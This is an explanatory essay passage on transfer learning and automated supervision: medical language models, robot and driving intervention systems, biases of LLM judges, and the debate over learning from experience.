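Genie 3 is an example of *transfer*, in which a model learns from a large body of general data and then applies that knowledge to a new task. Language models do the same in medicine. To predict the next word in textbooks, case reports and guidelines, a model has to learn a lot about which diseases cause which symptoms. A hospital can then give it a patient's notes without first training it on thousands of similar patients.

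Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the number of cases a learner needs. In the earlier example with ten yes-or-no facts about a patient, the learner needed about 28 million cases. If the medical literature shows that only three of those facts matter, there are eight contexts, and 220,000 cases are enough.

Prior knowledge can also protect against misleading records. A language model trained on text about asthma could flag the pneumonia model's rule as suspect and check thousands of other patterns that a busy doctor would never look at.

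Prior knowledge can't correct a mistake that the whole profession shares. A model trained on the medical writing of the early 1980s might well have recommended the drugs for irregular heartbeat that later turned out to increase deaths.

### Medical language models with patients and doctors

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, tested a tool based on GPT-4o that read clinicians' notes during appointments and warned them about possible mistakes. The study, which Penda published with OpenAI in 2025, covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

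This is impressive for a general model that had no training on Penda's patients, and it is evidence against the fifth premise. But the reviewers judged errors from the written records, so some of the improvement could come from better notes. The two groups of patients did not differ significantly in how they reported feeling afterwards. Clinicians ignored many warnings until Penda began coaching them. OpenAI also has an interest in a good result.

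Medical knowledge is less useful when nobody supplies the right facts about the patient. In a randomised experiment published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where they should seek care. Language models that received the full scenario named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who discussed the scenario with the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. Users often left out important details. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting those details from users, but an exam score doesn't show how well a model will do with a real person.

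Illnesses also change, so a model has to revise its judgment as new evidence arrives. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested this on the records of 2,000 intensive care patients. At several points during each stay, a model estimated the chance that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours, once from the patient's current condition alone and once with its own previous estimate as well. Seeing the previous estimate made the new one less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%.

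To find out why, the researchers kept the evidence the same and changed only the previous estimate. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 percentage points, so the previous estimate had roughly a third of the weight. At that rate, a single mistake might fade fairly quickly. A first estimate that was 50 points too high would add about 16 points to the second and about five to the third, assuming the model always received only its latest estimate.

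The model also raised its estimate more after strong signs that a patient was getting worse (45 points on average) than it lowered it after equally strong signs of improvement (26 points). Its estimate could therefore remain too high after a patient deteriorated and then recovered. Telling the model to consider the evidence first, or to avoid relying on its earlier answer, did not make its updates reliable.

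A major limitation of these results is that the main model did barely better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.54, so it was mostly replacing one poor estimate with another. The problem appeared in all eight models in the study, but all were small by current standards, so the results don't show how the best current models would do.

### Software that intervenes

If engaged supervisors are scarce, a developer could train software to do their job. *UniIntervene++* does this for a robot arm that learns tasks such as inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. Its intervention agent repeatedly chooses whether to leave the learner in control, steer the arm back towards a path from a successful demonstration, or run a program that combines ready-made movements. The agent gets the same task reward as the learner, minus a small penalty for each intervention and for taking too long, so it learns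 to intervene when helping raises the task reward by more than the penalty.

An agent like this could keep helping long after the learner needed it, because help usually works. To prevent this, the system regularly stops the agent from helping for a while and measures how far the arm gets. If the learner does well several times in a row, these periods become longer.

Averaged over five tasks, the robot had a success rate of 89.7% and a human intervention rate of 0.8%. An existing method that relied on a person to intervene had a success rate of 83.7% and an intervention rate of 54%. This is the strongest evidence here that learners don't need a constant human supervisor.

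However, a person could still take over in an emergency, and most failures on these tasks do little harm beyond wasting time. People provided the demonstrations, and the robot got a reliable signal of whether it had completed the task, whereas a sepsis patient's chart has no similarly reliable signal of success.

In driving, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, propose a system that decides when to hand control to an expert, which may be a person, a set of rules or another trained policy. A group of neural networks predicts what will happen next, and the system combines the predictions into a danger score:

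F = βc + (1 − β)σ

Here c is the predicted chance of a safety violation, σ is the uncertainty of the predictions and β sets the balance between them. The system hands over control when F exceeds a threshold, which is lower in situations where its recent predictions have been poor.

For example, if β is 0.5, c is 0.2 and σ is 0.6, then F is 0.4. On a familiar road, the threshold might be 0.66, which is above F, so the learner keeps control. On an unfamiliar road, it might fall to 0.34, which is below F, so the expert takes over. The learner then trains on what the expert did. Hu and colleagues report fewer safety violations in simulated driving, recorded traffic scenes and tests with a small ground robot.

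The weak point is σ, which averages each network's uncertainty about its own prediction but doesn't measure how much the networks disagree. If all the networks are confident and wrong, σ will be low, even if they are wrong in different ways. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a harmless object could then have a low danger score when it most needs help.

### Language models as judges

In medicine, language models can evaluate the output of other systems, such as clinical notes or suggested diagnoses. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of this approach. In studies that compared the models with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied a lot between tasks.

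The judges also have known biases. They may give a higher rating to the first of two answers, a longer answer, fluent but weak reasoning, or an answer from a related model. Researchers can reduce these biases by changing the order of the answers, hiding which model wrote them, or combining several judges.

A more serious problem is that a judge may have the same blind spots as the model it evaluates. Suppose a diagnostic model makes 100 errors. A judge that catches 80% of every kind of error will miss 20. A judge that shares the misconception behind 50 of the errors will miss all 50, and if it catches 80% of the rest, it will miss ten more, for a total of 60. This second judge would also agree with the model more often, so it could easily look more reliable than the first.

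A judge therefore needs an independent standard. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean provides one. For the robot arm, the standard is whether the plug went in. For a medical judge, the standard is usually the opinion of human experts, so the judge inherits any mistake those experts share.

Automated judges can still be useful, because experts have to check only a sample of their work. Suppose a hospital wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a judge misses no more than 1% of dangerous recommendations. By the rule for clean records, the judge has to catch 300 dangerous recommendations without missing any. If one recommendation in 100 is dangerous, doctors would have to review about 30,000 to find that many, which would cost $450,000 at $15 per review. The judge could then check millions of recommendations for very little money. But a new version of the diagnostic model may make different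 mistakes, so the hospital would have to repeat at least part of the test.

### The dispute over learning from experience

Researchers also disagree more broadly about whether AI systems need their own experience at all. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of temporal-difference learning, argue that AI is running out of useful human data. They expect future systems to learn mostly from their own actions over months or years, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world instead of people's opinions of whether an action looks good. For example, a health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate, sleep and step count.

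The essay makes a strong case that human judgment limits what a system can learn from human ratings. A person who rates a treatment plan before anyone tries it can't reward a good idea that they fail to recognise. But the health example works because, as in the HeartSteps project, signals arrive every day and mistakes do little harm. That isn't true for a patient with a possible tumour. Silver and Sutton partly accept this, noting that a new drug will still need real trials and that the time these take could slow AI's progress.

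The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in a June 2025 essay that language models are hard to use as employees because they don't get better at a job by doing it. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending them away and writing instructions for the next student. No student gets to practise, however good the instructions are. A new doctor, by contrast, gradually learns which colleagues to call and which test results to distrust.

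One reply is that developers can get the same effect by collecting data from workplaces and retraining their models often. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, made a similar argument on Patel's podcast in 2025. They thought that even if AI algorithms stopped improving, companies could automate most office work within about five years by gathering enough data on each kind of task.

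A Waymo car doesn't need to learn during a trip, because a later software update can apply lessons from that trip to the whole fleet. This way of learning is clumsier than a person's, but the size of the fleet largely makes up for that.

A model could also keep notes on its past work and read them before the next task, which requires no retraining. But Zeng and Zhang found that seeing an earlier judgment made later ones worse more often than better. Notes that recorded what eventually happened to the patient would be more useful than notes of the model's opinions.

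In medicine, the main problem is what the records contain, and retraining models more often wouldn't solve it. If Epic had retrained its sepsis model every night, the model would still have learned from doctors' antibiotic orders. A hospital that wants its model to learn about patients whom doctors overlook has to test some of those patients.
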